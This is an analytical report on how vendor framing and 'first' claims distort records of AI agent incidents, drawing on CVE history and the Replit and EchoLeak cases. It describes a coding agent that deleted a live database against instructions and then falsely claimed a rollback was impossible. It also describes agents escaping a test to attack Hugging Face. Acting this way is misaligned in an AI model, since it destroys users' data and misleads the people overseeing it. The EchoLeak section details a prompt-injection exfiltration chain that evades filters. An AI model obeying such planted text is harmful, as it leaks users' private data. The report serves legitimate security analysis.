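# How novelty claims and vendor framing distort the public record of AI agent incidents

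## How an AI agent incident enters the public record

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or other software. If asked about a bug, a chatbot describes a fix, while an agent can search the files, rewrite some of them, run the tests and put the new version on a live server. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on a definition, but that agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. How much good or harm an agent can do depends on which systems its tools can reach and how often a person must approve a step.

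Agents make mistakes, people attack them, and people use them to attack others. The public learns of these incidents from company statements, news stories, lists of software flaws, threat reports (companies' published accounts of attacks they have observed) and incident databases (public collections of AI incidents or hazards, drawn mostly from the news). The first account usually comes from somebody with a stake in the event. Vendor framing is a company's description of an event connected with a product, service or model it sells. A novelty claim is a claim that the event is the first of its kind, new or unprecedented. Both may be accurate. Each case has to be checked separately to see whether they skew the later record, and whether towards alarm or towards calm.

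### Flaws, demonstrations, hazards and incidents

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. The standard public list of software vulnerabilities is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each one an identifier. A proof of concept is a demonstration that an attack works, made without harming a real victim.

To define events rather than flaws, many databases and policy papers start from the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Security teams also count unauthorised access as an incident, even if nobody can show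 a further loss, and this wider definition is more useful for agents.

Two events from the summer of 2025 show why these terms matter. In June, researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data without the user clicking on the malicious content. This is called a zero-click attack because it needs no deliberate action by the victim. In July, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compare the two in *The Agent Incident Registry*. The Replit deletion was an incident. The email attack, known as EchoLeak, was a proof of concept that exposed a real vulnerability, and it was also a hazard while the flaw remained open in a product with customers, but they found no documented harm to any customer.

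Their registry holds 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and 2026, and 184 of these involved actual harm. Of the 487, 285 are research demonstrations or flaws that finders or vendors disclosed responsibly, and only 5 of those involved harm. The other 202 are attacks in the field or failures without an attacker, and 179 of those involved harm. A writer could therefore cite either 487 "agent incidents" or 184 from the same registry, and a trend line based on all 487 would partly reflect how active researchers were.

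The choice of word can also determine who has to report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and editors compile from news reports, accepts near harm as well as harm. The OECD's definition of an incident excludes near misses. The EU's AI Act sets reporting deadlines of between 2 and 15 days for "serious incidents", which mainly means harm that has happened. California's law on frontier models also covers some events that precede any harm, such as a model deceiving its developer outside a test to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

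### One deletion, from screen to policy paper

Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, spent part of July 2025 building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs code from plain-English requests. Around 18 July the agent deleted his production database, which held the application's live data, although Lemkin had told it to change nothing without permission. He found the loss himself and posted about it on X, with screenshots, so the first public account came from a user. He could see the damage and the agent's messages, but presumably not Replit's internal logs. According to those messages, which misled him, every version of the database was gone and a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible. On 19 July Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked after all.

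Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on X on 20 July. In the post, quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, Masad called the deletion unacceptable, pointed to backups with a one-click restore, and promised a refund and a postmortem. A vendor is best placed to know what happened because it holds the logs and permission settings, but it also has customers to keep. Masad's statement is more credible because he confirmed the worst part of Lemkin's complaint. His remark about backups was convenient for Replit, but it matched what Lemkin had already found.

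The technology site The Register then covered the incident, working mainly from Lemkin's posts. Its article, archived in the AI Incident Database as *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), already reported that the rollback had succeeded. Replit had not yet responded to the reporter's request for comment. By 23 July, Fortune (2025) had spoken to Lemkin, quoted Masad, and reported that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It also treated the agent's output as testimony, describing the agent as "admitting" that it had panicked. But a language model's explanation of its own conduct is also generated text, and this agent's output had just been wrong about the rollback.

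The databases came next, and their entries differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* rests on five press reports, one of which, from The Cyber Express, says the agent deleted a codebase (the program itself) instead of a database. The entry's editor wrote "reportedly" throughout and noted the false claim about the rollback, but kept "significant data loss" in the description. The OECD runs an automated monitor that groups news articles and generates text about them. In its entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), that text gives the result as "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had the data back.

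Neither database had the evidence needed to determine the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Public databases depend on voluntary reports and published material, so they usually lack the sensitive parts, such as the agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. An automated classification in the AI Incident Database lists the AI as the main cause and files the event under lack of capability or robustness. But one of Masad's fixes was to separate development and production databases automatically, which suggests that the platform's design had let an agent working on a draft reach live data. These explanations can both be true, and nobody outside Replit can weigh them without the logs.

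Policy documents often leave out the names when they mention such events. GMU CARE's *Agentic AI* (2026), a George Mason University brief for policymakers in Virginia, says that coding agents have "permanently deleted production files and databases", but gives no case or source. The sentence may not refer to Replit. In April 2026 another coding agent wiped the production database and all the backups of a company called PocketOS, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Singapore's framework gives "deleting a production codebase" as an example of disruption, but it names no case either, so readers have no clear way to check either statement.

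Attacks enter the record in a similar way, but the first account often comes from a security firm or AI laboratory that detects the attack and describes it in a threat report. The victim may stay silent, and outsiders can then check the account only if the firm or laboratory publishes indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that let others look for the same attack on their own systems.

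### Who wants which label

A security firm that announces a "first" gets press coverage and customers who want protection against what it found. Researchers get credit for priority, which helps their careers, and reporters get a headline. The claim hurts anyone who made the discovery earlier, as well as defenders who spend money on the new threat while thieves keep getting in with stolen passwords. Still, the word can be justified. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a field with an extensive academic literature and relatively few documented operational incidents, in which attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheap and reliable methods such as phishing. In such a field, the first confirmed use of an attack outside the laboratory is newsworthy, and defenders should hear about it early, before every detail is firm.

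"Novel" is a separate claim because it concerns the method, and the first theft by an agent might use a very old trick. "Unprecedented" appeals most to the party that the event embarrasses, because it implies that nobody could have prepared. An AI laboratory that uses the word also advertises how capable its models are. OpenAI used it to describe its own agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a note in the George Mason brief, others have disputed that description. Regulators can also gain from the word, because a new kind of event supports a request for new powers, but they lose if they write rules for a novelty and neglect an ordinary failure. Responders may have a sound reason to use it when the procedures they trained on do not fit the incident.

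By contrast, the labels "theoretical" and "expected behaviour" play down a reported flaw. They spare the product's maker an urgent repair and bad publicity, and they can deprive the finder of credit and users of a warning. People confuse two meanings of "theoretical": that nobody has shown the attack to work, and that researchers have shown it works but nobody has yet seen a criminal use it. The scarcity of operational incidents that Pustozerova and colleagues describe is a fair reason to use the word in the second sense, but not in the first once a working proof of concept exists.

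A maker that calls an agent's behaviour "expected" can find legitimate support in the rules for CVE numbering authorities, the organisations that may assign CVE identifiers. The authority with the most appropriate remit gets the first opportunity to assign, and that is often the product's maker. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), an authority may decline to treat a default setting as a vulnerability if the setting is consistently well documented and widely known. It should also decline if an authorised user has made a well-documented change to the settings. So if a customer switches off an agent's approval prompts against clear advice, the maker can reasonably call the resulting behaviour expected. But authorities are also required to treat surprising or under-documented defaults as vulnerabilities, so a maker that makes this claim ought to be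 able to show that users expected the behaviour.

None of these motives makes a label false.

### First among what?

Every claim to be first is relative to a reference class, the set of events being compared. Historians of computing have argued for decades over which machine was the first computer, and the answer depends on how "computer" is defined. The Computer History Museum's *The Neverending Quest for "Firsts"* argues that claims to firsts are fundamentally disputes about terms. It repeats a remark by the museum's former curator Mike Williams that anything can be a first with enough adjectives in front of the noun.

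Suppose a food wholesaler lets an AI agent pay its invoices. A thief sends an invoice containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the supplier's bank details with the thief's. The agent follows it and pays €40,000 into the thief's account. This is called prompt injection, in which an AI system reads text placed in other material and follows it as an instruction. A security firm investigates the incident, wants to announce it as a first, and has several drafts of the announcement to choose from.

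1. *The first invoice fraud.* False, by a very long way.
2. *The first invoice fraud by an AI agent.* Nobody can know. Another company may have lost money in the same way and blamed a clerk, or kept quiet. The word "by" is loose as well, since a person planned the theft.
3. *The first publicly documented invoice fraud through prompt injection.* Anyone can now refute the claim by finding an earlier report, though a search in English alone would prove little.
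4. *The first such fraud that both the victim and the agent's maker have confirmed.* Very likely true, because victims and makers have so many reasons to say nothing.
5. *The first such fraud at a food wholesaler that both parties have confirmed.* Almost certainly true, and of no use to anybody.

An event is first in a class if it belongs to the class and no earlier event does. It is then also first in every narrower class that contains it, but an event that is first in a narrow class may not be first in a broader one. Adding a qualifier that fits the event can therefore make a false "first" claim true, but never a true one false. With enough qualifiers, the event becomes the only member of its class. "Documented" and "confirmed" also change the claim from one about when events happened to one about when they were disclosed, so which case counts as the "first confirmed" depends partly on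 how willing people were to talk.

Real novelty claims also combine several conditions. The George Mason brief presents the Hugging Face break-in as the first documented case of a commercial AI agent that escaped a controlled test and then launched an unauthorised cyberattack. Each condition excludes other incidents that might have come first, and a careful reader would want to know which ones. The wholesaler's competitors, meanwhile, need to know that a thief has redirected a payment with hidden text in an invoice, and that warning is just as urgent whether the case was the first or the ninth.

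### A test for distortion

A complaint about hype has little value unless evidence could show it to be wrong. This report treats the record as distorted when it differs from what the evidence supports in a way that changes a count, a category, a severity or a cause.

An incident count changes when one event is recorded twice or two are recorded as one. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates out of 602 candidate records, without which their catalogue would have been nearly a quarter larger. News-based databases can also combine separate events. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the OECD's monitor tends to pick up composite stories alongside single incidents. Wording can change an incident's category or severity. A paper on EchoLeak has "real-world exploit" in its title, and a reader who relies on that phrase may file a demonstration as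 an attack on customers. The word "permanent" in the OECD's Replit entry changes how severe that incident appears. The stated cause can change even within one document. The George Mason brief's main text blames an AI agent for a breach that exposed the health data of 483,126 patients, but its endnote gives the root cause as a misconfigured database at a company that sells such agents.

A sensational headline that changes none of the four does not count as distortion, and neither does an entry that keeps its "reportedly". The definition also covers understatement, as when a vulnerability is never listed because the vendor called it expected behavior. The test compares the record with the evidence that somebody has produced, so it does not require an incident to have a single true version. Pustozerova and colleagues allow that there may not be one, since the people and agents involved may leave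 different "realities" behind. Where a company keeps the logs to itself, the right verdict may be that nobody outside can tell whether the record is distorted.

Five questions put the test to work on any case:

1. What did the first account claim, in its exact words and with its qualifiers?
2. What evidence did its author publish, and could an outsider check it?
3. Who disputed the claim, and what did they stand to gain?
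4. What did the author or anyone else later correct?
5. Did the databases, vulnerability lists and policy papers take up the correction, or do they still carry the first version?

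## Software vulnerability records before AI agents

Security specialists were arguing about names, counts and vendors' motives decades before an AI agent deleted a database. The main record they built, the CVE list, began as a way to solve a bookkeeping problem.

### One flaw, three names

A flaw discovered in 1991 exposed files shared over NFS, a system that lets computers on a network use each other's disks. Intruders could gain access to a file by guessing the "handle" that identified it. By the end of the decade the flaw had three names. The security company ISS listed it as "nfs-guess" in its X-Force database, and the scanning program CyberCop called it "NFS file handle guessing check". CERT, a response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, had covered it with other flaws in an advisory about patches for Sun's operating system. Readers could only tell that all three referred to the same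 flaw by reading the descriptions and using their own judgement.

*Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) used flaws in NFS as an example to argue for what became CVE. Mann and Christey worked at MITRE, a non-profit company that gives technical support to the US government, and were trying to connect the security tools on MITRE's own network. They could not count the NFS flaws. CyberCop had 13 separate tests for NFS problems, but each cited the same six CERT advisories. A search of X-Force gave 20 results, and a search of a third database, INFILSEC, gave 4. A vendor could truthfully have advertised 20 results against a competitor's 4, and customers could not have worked out what the difference meant.

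Mann and Christey proposed a minimal list in which each vulnerability would have a unique name and a description just long enough to distinguish it from the others. They left out severity, cause and even the affected operating system, because every extra field would give people something more to disagree about. They pointed to chemistry, where chemists needed a list of elements before they could develop a theory. Lavoisier and his colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev arranged the elements in a table.

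A shared list also meant fewer translation tables to maintain. Translating directly between every pair of *n* databases requires *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tables, while mapping each one to a common list requires only *n*. For 20 databases, that is 20 tables instead of 190.

This approach loses some precision because an entry in one database may cover several on the list. Mann and Christey therefore suggested three relations: an entry can equal another, subsume it (include it along with other flaws), or intersect it (share some features). Equality and subsumption can be chained across databases. If a CERT advisory subsumes a CVE entry, and that entry equals one in X-Force, the advisory also subsumes the X-Force entry. Intersection can't be chained this way because two entries can each overlap a third and have nothing in common with each other.

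Christey and Mann presented the idea for the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list at a Purdue University workshop in January 1999, as MITRE later recounted, and the list came out that September. According to Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000), security companies immediately announced products that used its terms. Some practitioners had reservations. In *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy*, a post to a mailing list for firewall specialists, Royds (1999) complained that the CVE board included academics and developers but no users. In a message that Doty (1999) replied to in the same discussion, Marcus Ranum called the list a good start but too basic. Ranum said his team would have had to add over 500 items to cover their own product's alerts, and he expected other vendors to "wait and see".

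### Who assigns the identifier

MITRE no longer decides every entry. A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it to the product's maker, which is often also the numbering authority that first decides whether the report describes a vulnerability. If it does, the authority decides how many vulnerabilities to count, usually giving separate identifiers to flaws that developers can fix independently. The authority then reserves each identifier, often while its engineers are still working on a fix, and later publishes a record with a description, the affected versions and a public reference.

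The first number in an identifier such as CVE-2014-0160 is the year in which an authority reserved the identifier or somebody made the flaw public. It does not date the programmer's mistake or any attack.

If the maker is not an authority, the finder can go to an authority that covers the product, or to an authority of last resort. A finder who is refused can appeal to the bodies that supervise the authorities. People who disagree with a published record can ask the programme to mark it as disputed.

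Mann and Christey wrote that vulnerability information, unlike the names of animals or elements, is often tied to commercial interests, and that the list might eventually need a single neutral authority to settle conflicts. The programme instead spread the work among many organisations, a good number of them vendors. There are decent reasons for this, since a vendor has the source code, knows which versions are affected, and can time the record to appear with the patch. A central office could not easily do this for every product in the world.

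But the maker also has to pay for the repair and explain it to customers. When it assigns identifiers, it influences the count by splitting or merging related flaws. When it declines to assign one, the list has no entry, and outsiders cannot tell a refusal from a flaw that nobody found. Some of the agent flaws that later sections describe never received a CVE. Makers do not always have an incentive to stay silent, but a company that records its own flaws scrupulously will look worse in a crude ranking than one that records few.

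### "Completely theoretical"

Software vendors played down flaws before any list of them existed. The most famous case involves the L0pht, a group of hackers who shared a loft in Boston and published flaws in commercial software. Their website displayed a quotation attributed to Microsoft, "That vulnerability is completely theoretical", and beneath it displayed their own slogan, "L0pht, Making the theoretical practical since 1992."

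That quotation, the standard example of a vendor dismissing a real flaw, has no named speaker, firm date or identified flaw. A maintainer of the Open Sourced Vulnerability Database, a rival catalogue to CVE, tried to trace it for OSVDB's *That Vulnerability is “Theoretical”!* (2017). He had remembered the speaker as Eric Allman, who wrote the mail program Sendmail. Former L0pht members told him that it was a Microsoft spokesperson and that the group had written a working exploit in reply, but nobody could confirm which flaw the dispute concerned. One member dated the slogan to about 1995 and said that 1992 referred to the group's founding. Another, Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, connected it with a Microsoft article that had called their password-cracking tool a theoretical risk. The recorded quarrel over that tool dates from 1997. The former members agree on the substance, and they may well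 be right.

Documents from the time are better evidence. In July 1997 Mudge, of the group L0pht, answered a magazine article that, by his account, had said Windows NT passwords would take some 5,000 years to break (L0pht, 1997). In a post to Bugtraq, a mailing list for security flaws, he explained that Windows still sent an older scrambled form of each password across the network, and that this form treated a 14-character password as two independent halves. If the password contains only letters, there are about 65 billion billion combinations to try when guessing all 14 together, but only about 16 billion when guessing each half separately. Microsoft had issued a fix, but as Mudge understood it, the fix cut off machines running Windows 95, which nearly every office still had. The word "theoretical" does not appear in the post, but Mudge pointed readers to a free program on the group's website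 that they could use to check the claim.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier analysed Microsoft's software for private connections over the internet and found five main weaknesses. *Windows NT Security Under Fire* (Oakes, 1998) reported Microsoft's reply that these were theoretical, previously discovered or already addressed by updates. This is Oakes's paraphrase, and it combines three different answers. A flaw that needed an update was presumably real. Microsoft still had a case. Schneier admitted that he had not known of some of the updates when he ran his tests, and Russ Cooper, who ran a mailing list on Windows NT security, agreed that people had already discussed most of the findings. In Cooper's view, Schneier's contribution was proof that some of them existed. Cooper also said that Microsoft tended to release fixes only after publicity.

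That last complaint drove the movement for full disclosure, the practice of publishing the details of a flaw. Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, gave its history from its supporters' side. From 1988 researchers reported flaws to CERT, which told the vendor and waited for a fix before publishing. Vendors had little reason to hurry, and many flaws went unfixed for years. A vendor could deny a flaw if the researcher published only a vague warning, or call it theoretical if the researcher published a technical description without working code. In Schneier's example, Niels Ferguson had found a flaw in an Intel system for encrypting digital video but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under American copyright law. Intel dismissed the break as "theoretical", and prospective buyers had to trust either Ferguson or Intel.

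Schneier was replying to Microsoft. A month earlier, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, by the manager of Microsoft's security response centre (Culp, 2001), had blamed the publication of step-by-step exploits for a year of destructive worms, including Code Red and Nimda. Culp noted that the worms used the published techniques and, in some cases, the same file names and identical code. He argued that publication had failed to frighten users into action, since few had installed patches that had been available for as much as a year.

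Schneier argued mainly that vendors, in his experience, acted once the details were public. Both men can be right, since published exploits can help people who write worms and also force companies to repair their products, but neither offered figures for comparing the two effects. Both also had a stake in the debate, as Culp worked for the company whose flaws people were publishing and Schneier had founded a security firm. Schneier at least raised the problem himself, saying he was tired of companies that published flaws to promote their products, though he added that a selfish motive does not make the information bad. Individual hackers also stood to gain. Goerzen and Coleman, in *Wearing Many Hats*, describe how negotiating the rules of disclosure helped hackers of the 1990s establish themselves as employable experts.

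Under the usual compromise, whoever finds a flaw warns the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. In *'Microsoft Was Freaking Out'* (Fisher, 2018), an oral history of the hacker group L0pht, the member known as Weld Pond describes how Microsoft proposed such an arrangement after the group published a flaw in Internet Explorer 4. Weld Pond called it "the first time" that finder and company had coordinated like this. CERT had been passing researchers' findings to vendors since the late 1980s, so the claim holds only for a narrower class of cases, perhaps direct dealings between hackers and Microsoft.

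### Five million computers

Sellers of protection have the opposite interest from makers of flawed products, and in early 1992 that interest produced a scare over the Michelangelo virus. The virus spread on floppy disks and destroyed data on infected machines if they were started on 6 March, the artist's birthday. *Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992) logs the coverage day by day and shows the estimated number of infected machines growing.

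On 29 January UPI reported that the Michelangelo virus accounted for 14 per cent of infection reports, about 6,000 in the previous year. The figure came from John McAfee, head of the largest antivirus company, who said each report represented a site with between one and 100 infected machines. Taken literally, that means between 6,000 and 600,000 machines. On 11 February Reuters wrote of "millions of personal computers" and gave McAfee's estimate of five million. Ten days later a product manager at one of his competitors also gave a figure of as many as five million.

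By 2 March the Associated Press was reporting that the virus "lies dormant in an estimated 5 million IBM-compatible personal computers worldwide". Television presenters read out the same sentence the next day. The reports still included the word "estimated", but no longer included the name or business of the man who made the estimate.

*The Little Virus That Didn't*, Smith's critique of the press coverage, includes McAfee's own account. He said he had projected the figure from a study in which 15 per cent of computers at 600 sites had the virus. If he had learned of those sites because they already had problems, the rate would be a poor guide to infections elsewhere. He also said that he had given reporters a range: "I said, '50,000 to 5 million, take your pick,' and they did." The upper figure is a hundred times the lower, so the range amounted to an admission that he did not know, but the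 press printed the upper figure. Charles Rutstein, a researcher at a computer security association, had told reporters to expect no more than 10,000 infected machines.

When the day came, reporters from USA Today and the Associated Press could find only a few thousand affected computers. Their count was too high because it included 2,400 at a New Jersey college that had only 400 machines with any virus and few with Michelangelo. AT&T lost data on two of its roughly 250,000 PCs. McAfee now estimated 10,000 affected computers worldwide, based on counting calls from victims and guessing that they made up 5 per cent of the total.

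McAfee's company expected more than $20 million in revenue that year, which many articles mentioned only in passing or left out. But sales do not explain the whole episode. McAfee said that he had never approached a reporter and that the scare had cost him money, because it brought "tons of calls" from people who had not paid for his software. Klaus Brunnstein, a professor in Hamburg, estimated that a quarter of American PCs had the virus, which would have been far more than five million, and the coverage mentioned no antivirus product of his. Reporters could also have found doubters before 6 March, since the Washington Post had questioned the large estimates on 17 February.

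Afterwards some vendors and journalists argued that the warnings had prevented the disaster. They could cite the demand for removal tools, since Symantec alone reported that more than 250,000 people had obtained its free program. Testing the argument would have required a count of how many of those people actually found the virus. Without that count, nobody could tell a successful warning from a false alarm. The later record does include the correction. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on March 6th* describes the five million as "reportedly" in danger and says that the virus reached only a few thousand machines.

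### What a count of flaws measures

CVE gave each software flaw a common name, and journalists and vendors soon began counting the names. *Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013) explains why the totals mislead. Steven Christey, by then a CVE veteran, and Brian Martin, who represented OSVDB, said they were "sick of" sloppy research built on their data. The paper offers a framework with examples from their years of maintaining vulnerability lists, but it contains no dataset and does not estimate how large each bias is.

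Selection bias enters software vulnerability records well before an entry exists, through researchers' choices of what to examine and databases' choices of which sources to monitor. A researcher picks a product, looks for the kinds of flaw he knows how to find, and may or may not publish the result. A database may then miss the publication or reject it. In August 2008, one researcher with a crude but effective method caused a large spike in reports of flaws involving symbolic links (files that point to other files). Anyone who took the chart at face value would have mistaken his work for a new danger.

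Publication bias concerns what people choose to release. For example, a prominent finder of flaws in industrial control systems had stopped publishing details because secrecy gave his new business an advantage. Christey and Martin expected articles to discuss the change in the number of such flaws without ever mentioning him.

Abstraction bias is the term for differences in what databases count as one entry. One database may give ten related flaws ten identifiers while another gives them a single identifier. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, is an example. According to notes on a talk by Price and Kouns, *BHUSA15* (2015), the security firm Secunia counted it as 210 vulnerabilities, apparently because so many products contained the faulty code. The speakers counted one, and some of the audience counted three. CVE has one main entry for it, CVE-2014-0160.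 Mann and Christey had raised this difficulty in 1999 and hoped that the existing tools would settle the right level of detail in practice, but fifteen years later they had not.

Measurement bias covers mistakes in checking and scoring a flaw. Researchers tend to overrate severity, while vendors tend to underrate it. Vague disclosures also cause bias, according to Christey and Martin, because analysts frequently score them for the worst possible impact. A finder can therefore get a higher severity score by explaining less.

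Black Hat's *Epidemiology Of Software Vulnerabilities* (2014) reproduces OSVDB's own totals, which fell 29 per cent from 11,029 in 2006 to 7,852 in 2011, then rose 38 per cent to 10,868 in 2013. These changes could reflect how secure software was, but they could also reflect how many people were looking for vulnerabilities or how many sources OSVDB's volunteers had time to read. A column published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, makes a similar point about CVE, describing it as a baseline for judging the coverage of tools but never for the state of security.

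### The attacks missing from threat reports

Lists of software flaws don't record who was attacked. For that, scholars and governments rely heavily on threat reports from security companies, which have their own selection problem. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021) collected 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 written by companies and 71 by independent research centres. The three scholars suspected that companies would concentrate on wealthy victims and neglect activists, journalists and charities, since public reports serve largely to advertise paid products.

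Of the 629 commercial reports, 82 (13 per cent) discussed a threat to civil society. Only 22 (4 per cent) made it their main subject, while 30 treated it as a secondary subject and 30 mentioned it in passing. Eight reports tracked the targeted use of commercial spyware, and two of these mentioned civil society as a target. When companies attributed attacks on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran 88 per cent of the time. The independent reports also found campaigns by governments that the commercial reports never linked to attacks on civil society, including Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia.

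A low percentage does not by itself prove neglect, because nobody knows what share of all attacks target civil society. The independent reports cannot supply that figure either. Many come from the Citizen Lab, a research group directed by Deibert that studies attacks on civil society, and the article acknowledges that such reporting has its own bias.

The article's case study of APT28, a hacking group attributed to Russian military intelligence, is more persuasive. Civil society made up 21 per cent of the targets in one APT28 campaign, close behind governments at 24 per cent, and a commercial investigation of another campaign put the share at 36 per cent. Yet of 57 commercial reports on APT28, 15 mentioned civil society and two gave it priority. (The article says that 39 reports left it out, but 57 minus 15 is 42, which matches the article's own figure of 74 per cent.) The comparison is still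 rough, because it sets a share of reports against a share of targets. But a reader who knew APT28 only from commercial reports would think of it as a threat to ministries and arms manufacturers.

A threat researcher at a prominent firm told the three scholars that companies publish an attack only if it has "something unique" about it, such as a tactic that nobody has described yet. This is a single interview, though it fits the pattern in the reports. If firms choose cases this way, routine password thefts will go unreported, and the published record will overrepresent new kinds of attack even when every claim to be first is true.

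Some in the industry see nothing improper here. Cybersecurity Dive quoted the security specialist Lenny Zeltser, who said that companies sometimes have to focus on what they know, and that society should look to publicly funded bodies if that isn't enough. This is a fair defence of the companies, but a legislator who treats their reports as a complete count would still be misled.

### If machines join the search

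The biases that Christey and Martin described would also affect a count that grew because machines were doing the searching. Suppose AI tools let researchers examine far more code, and a list that added 20,000 flaws one year adds 40,000 the next, while attackers exploit 2 per cent of each year's entries.

Christey and Martin's example of the industrious researcher of 2008 helps to interpret these numbers. A tool that searches more code more quickly will produce more entries even if the code is no worse, so the doubling would be poor evidence that software had become twice as dangerous in a year. However, if the exploited share stays at 2 per cent while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from 400 to 800. That share includes only exploitation that somebody has noticed, and there has been little time to notice it for the newest flaws.

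Suppose the maker of a tool that finds software flaws publishes a list of 1,000 it has found, with 50 marked as fixed. The maker has an obvious interest in emphasizing the total, which shows what its tool can do, while a firm that sells help with choosing which flaws to fix has an interest in emphasizing the 5 per cent. The low share of fixes might reflect slow or overworked maintainers, recent reports, or fixes that nobody has recorded yet, and each would call for a different response.

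### A flaw is not an event

CVE records software flaws, which anyone with the affected version of a program can test for, even years later and without the finder's cooperation. This is how Mudge could respond to a magazine article with a piece of software. A CVE for AI incidents would provide a useful shared name, but outsiders could not test its records in the same way, because an incident such as the Replit deletion happens once, to a particular party, and they cannot rerun it.

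Software flaws and incidents do not correspond one to one. A single flaw can let a worm into thousands of machines, while most recorded flaws are not known to have been exploited. An agent can also destroy a database using only the permissions its owner gave it, and a numbering authority might then find no flaw in the code to list. A product's CVE count can therefore overstate the harm done with it or miss the harm entirely.

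Even the part of the record that works well for ordinary software is less clear for AI agents. A language model may follow a hidden instruction on one attempt and not on the next, and a company can change a model on its servers without giving customers the old version to test. A researcher who reports such a flaw may be unable to reproduce it a month later, whether or not the company has fixed it.

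Mann and Christey could leave severity and cause off their list because people with the software could investigate those for themselves. Harm and cause are most of what people want to know about an AI agent incident, so a list with only names and descriptions would postpone every serious dispute. Mann and Christey's three relations would still be useful. A newspaper story that combines two agent failures subsumes each of them, and a vendor's report may equal one database entry and only intersect another. Editors who recorded those links would know when they were discussing the same incident, even if they disagreed about how bad it was.

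## EchoLeak and the claim of the first zero-click AI vulnerability

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, answers an employee's question by searching the email, files and chats the employee has permission to see. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of the start-up Aim Security, found that an outsider could use this search to steal company data by sending a single email. Aim told Microsoft, which attempted a fix in April, found further problems and completed the fix in May. On 11 June, Aim announced the flaw, EchoLeak, as the first zero-click AI vulnerability. Microsoft published the identifier CVE-2025-32711 for it the same day, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and Aim knew of none.

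### How the attack worked

The attack starts with an email from outside the company. Microsoft had a filter to catch emails containing hidden instructions for Copilot, but Aim's researchers worded their instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient, and the filter missed them. The researchers also added headings on common office subjects, such as leave and staff training, so that a search on any of them would probably return the email. When an employee later asked Copilot about one of these subjects, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own documents.

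Copilot then followed the email's instructions. It put the most sensitive information it had retrieved into a web address and included that address in its answer as the location of an image. Microsoft stripped outside links from Copilot's answers but had overlooked a less common way of writing them. The employee's browser fetched the image automatically, sending the private data with the request. Microsoft had also limited the browser to loading images from approved sites, but one of those sites belonged to a service in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, that would forward requests to any address, including the attacker's.

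The attack needs no click, but the employee has to ask Copilot a question. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, wrote that Copilot scans a user's emails in the background, which suggests that the theft could happen while the employee was away. Goldman had exclusive advance access to the story and had interviewed Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss. In Aim's write-up, Copilot finds the email only when it looks for material to answer a question. This hardly reduces the danger, because people who have an assistant generally use it, but it matters when comparing EchoLeak with older attacks, which also began with an ordinary request from the victim.

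### Four versions of one claim

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Aim's write-up (Ravia, 2025), makes the claim in several forms. The summary calls EchoLeak the "first known zero-click AI vulnerability". A later passage describes it as, "as far as we know", the first in "a major AI application" to need no specific user interaction and to result in concrete damage. The conclusion calls it the first practical attack that adversaries could weaponize against an application built on a language model.

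Ravia states the claim most carefully in the questions and answers at the end. He calls EchoLeak the first zero-click flaw in a widely used generative AI product that depends mainly on an AI weakness, needs no particular behaviour from the user and does not restrict which data can leak. He also acknowledges earlier attacks, but writes that in those the user had to direct the chatbot to the malicious material, or the attacker could extract only very limited data. The conditions in this version let readers test the claim, but the title omits them.

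Aim had a commercial interest in the subject. In the same questions and answers, it recommends its own "real-time guardrails", which it says protect any AI agent against this kind of flaw.

### What Rehberger had already shown

Images that load automatically were a known way to steal data from chatbots by April 2023. That month, *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) described a method by Roman Samoilenko that leaked ChatGPT conversations through a one-pixel image. The victim first had to paste the attacker's text into the chat, so Samoilenko's method added that text to whatever the victim copied from a web page.

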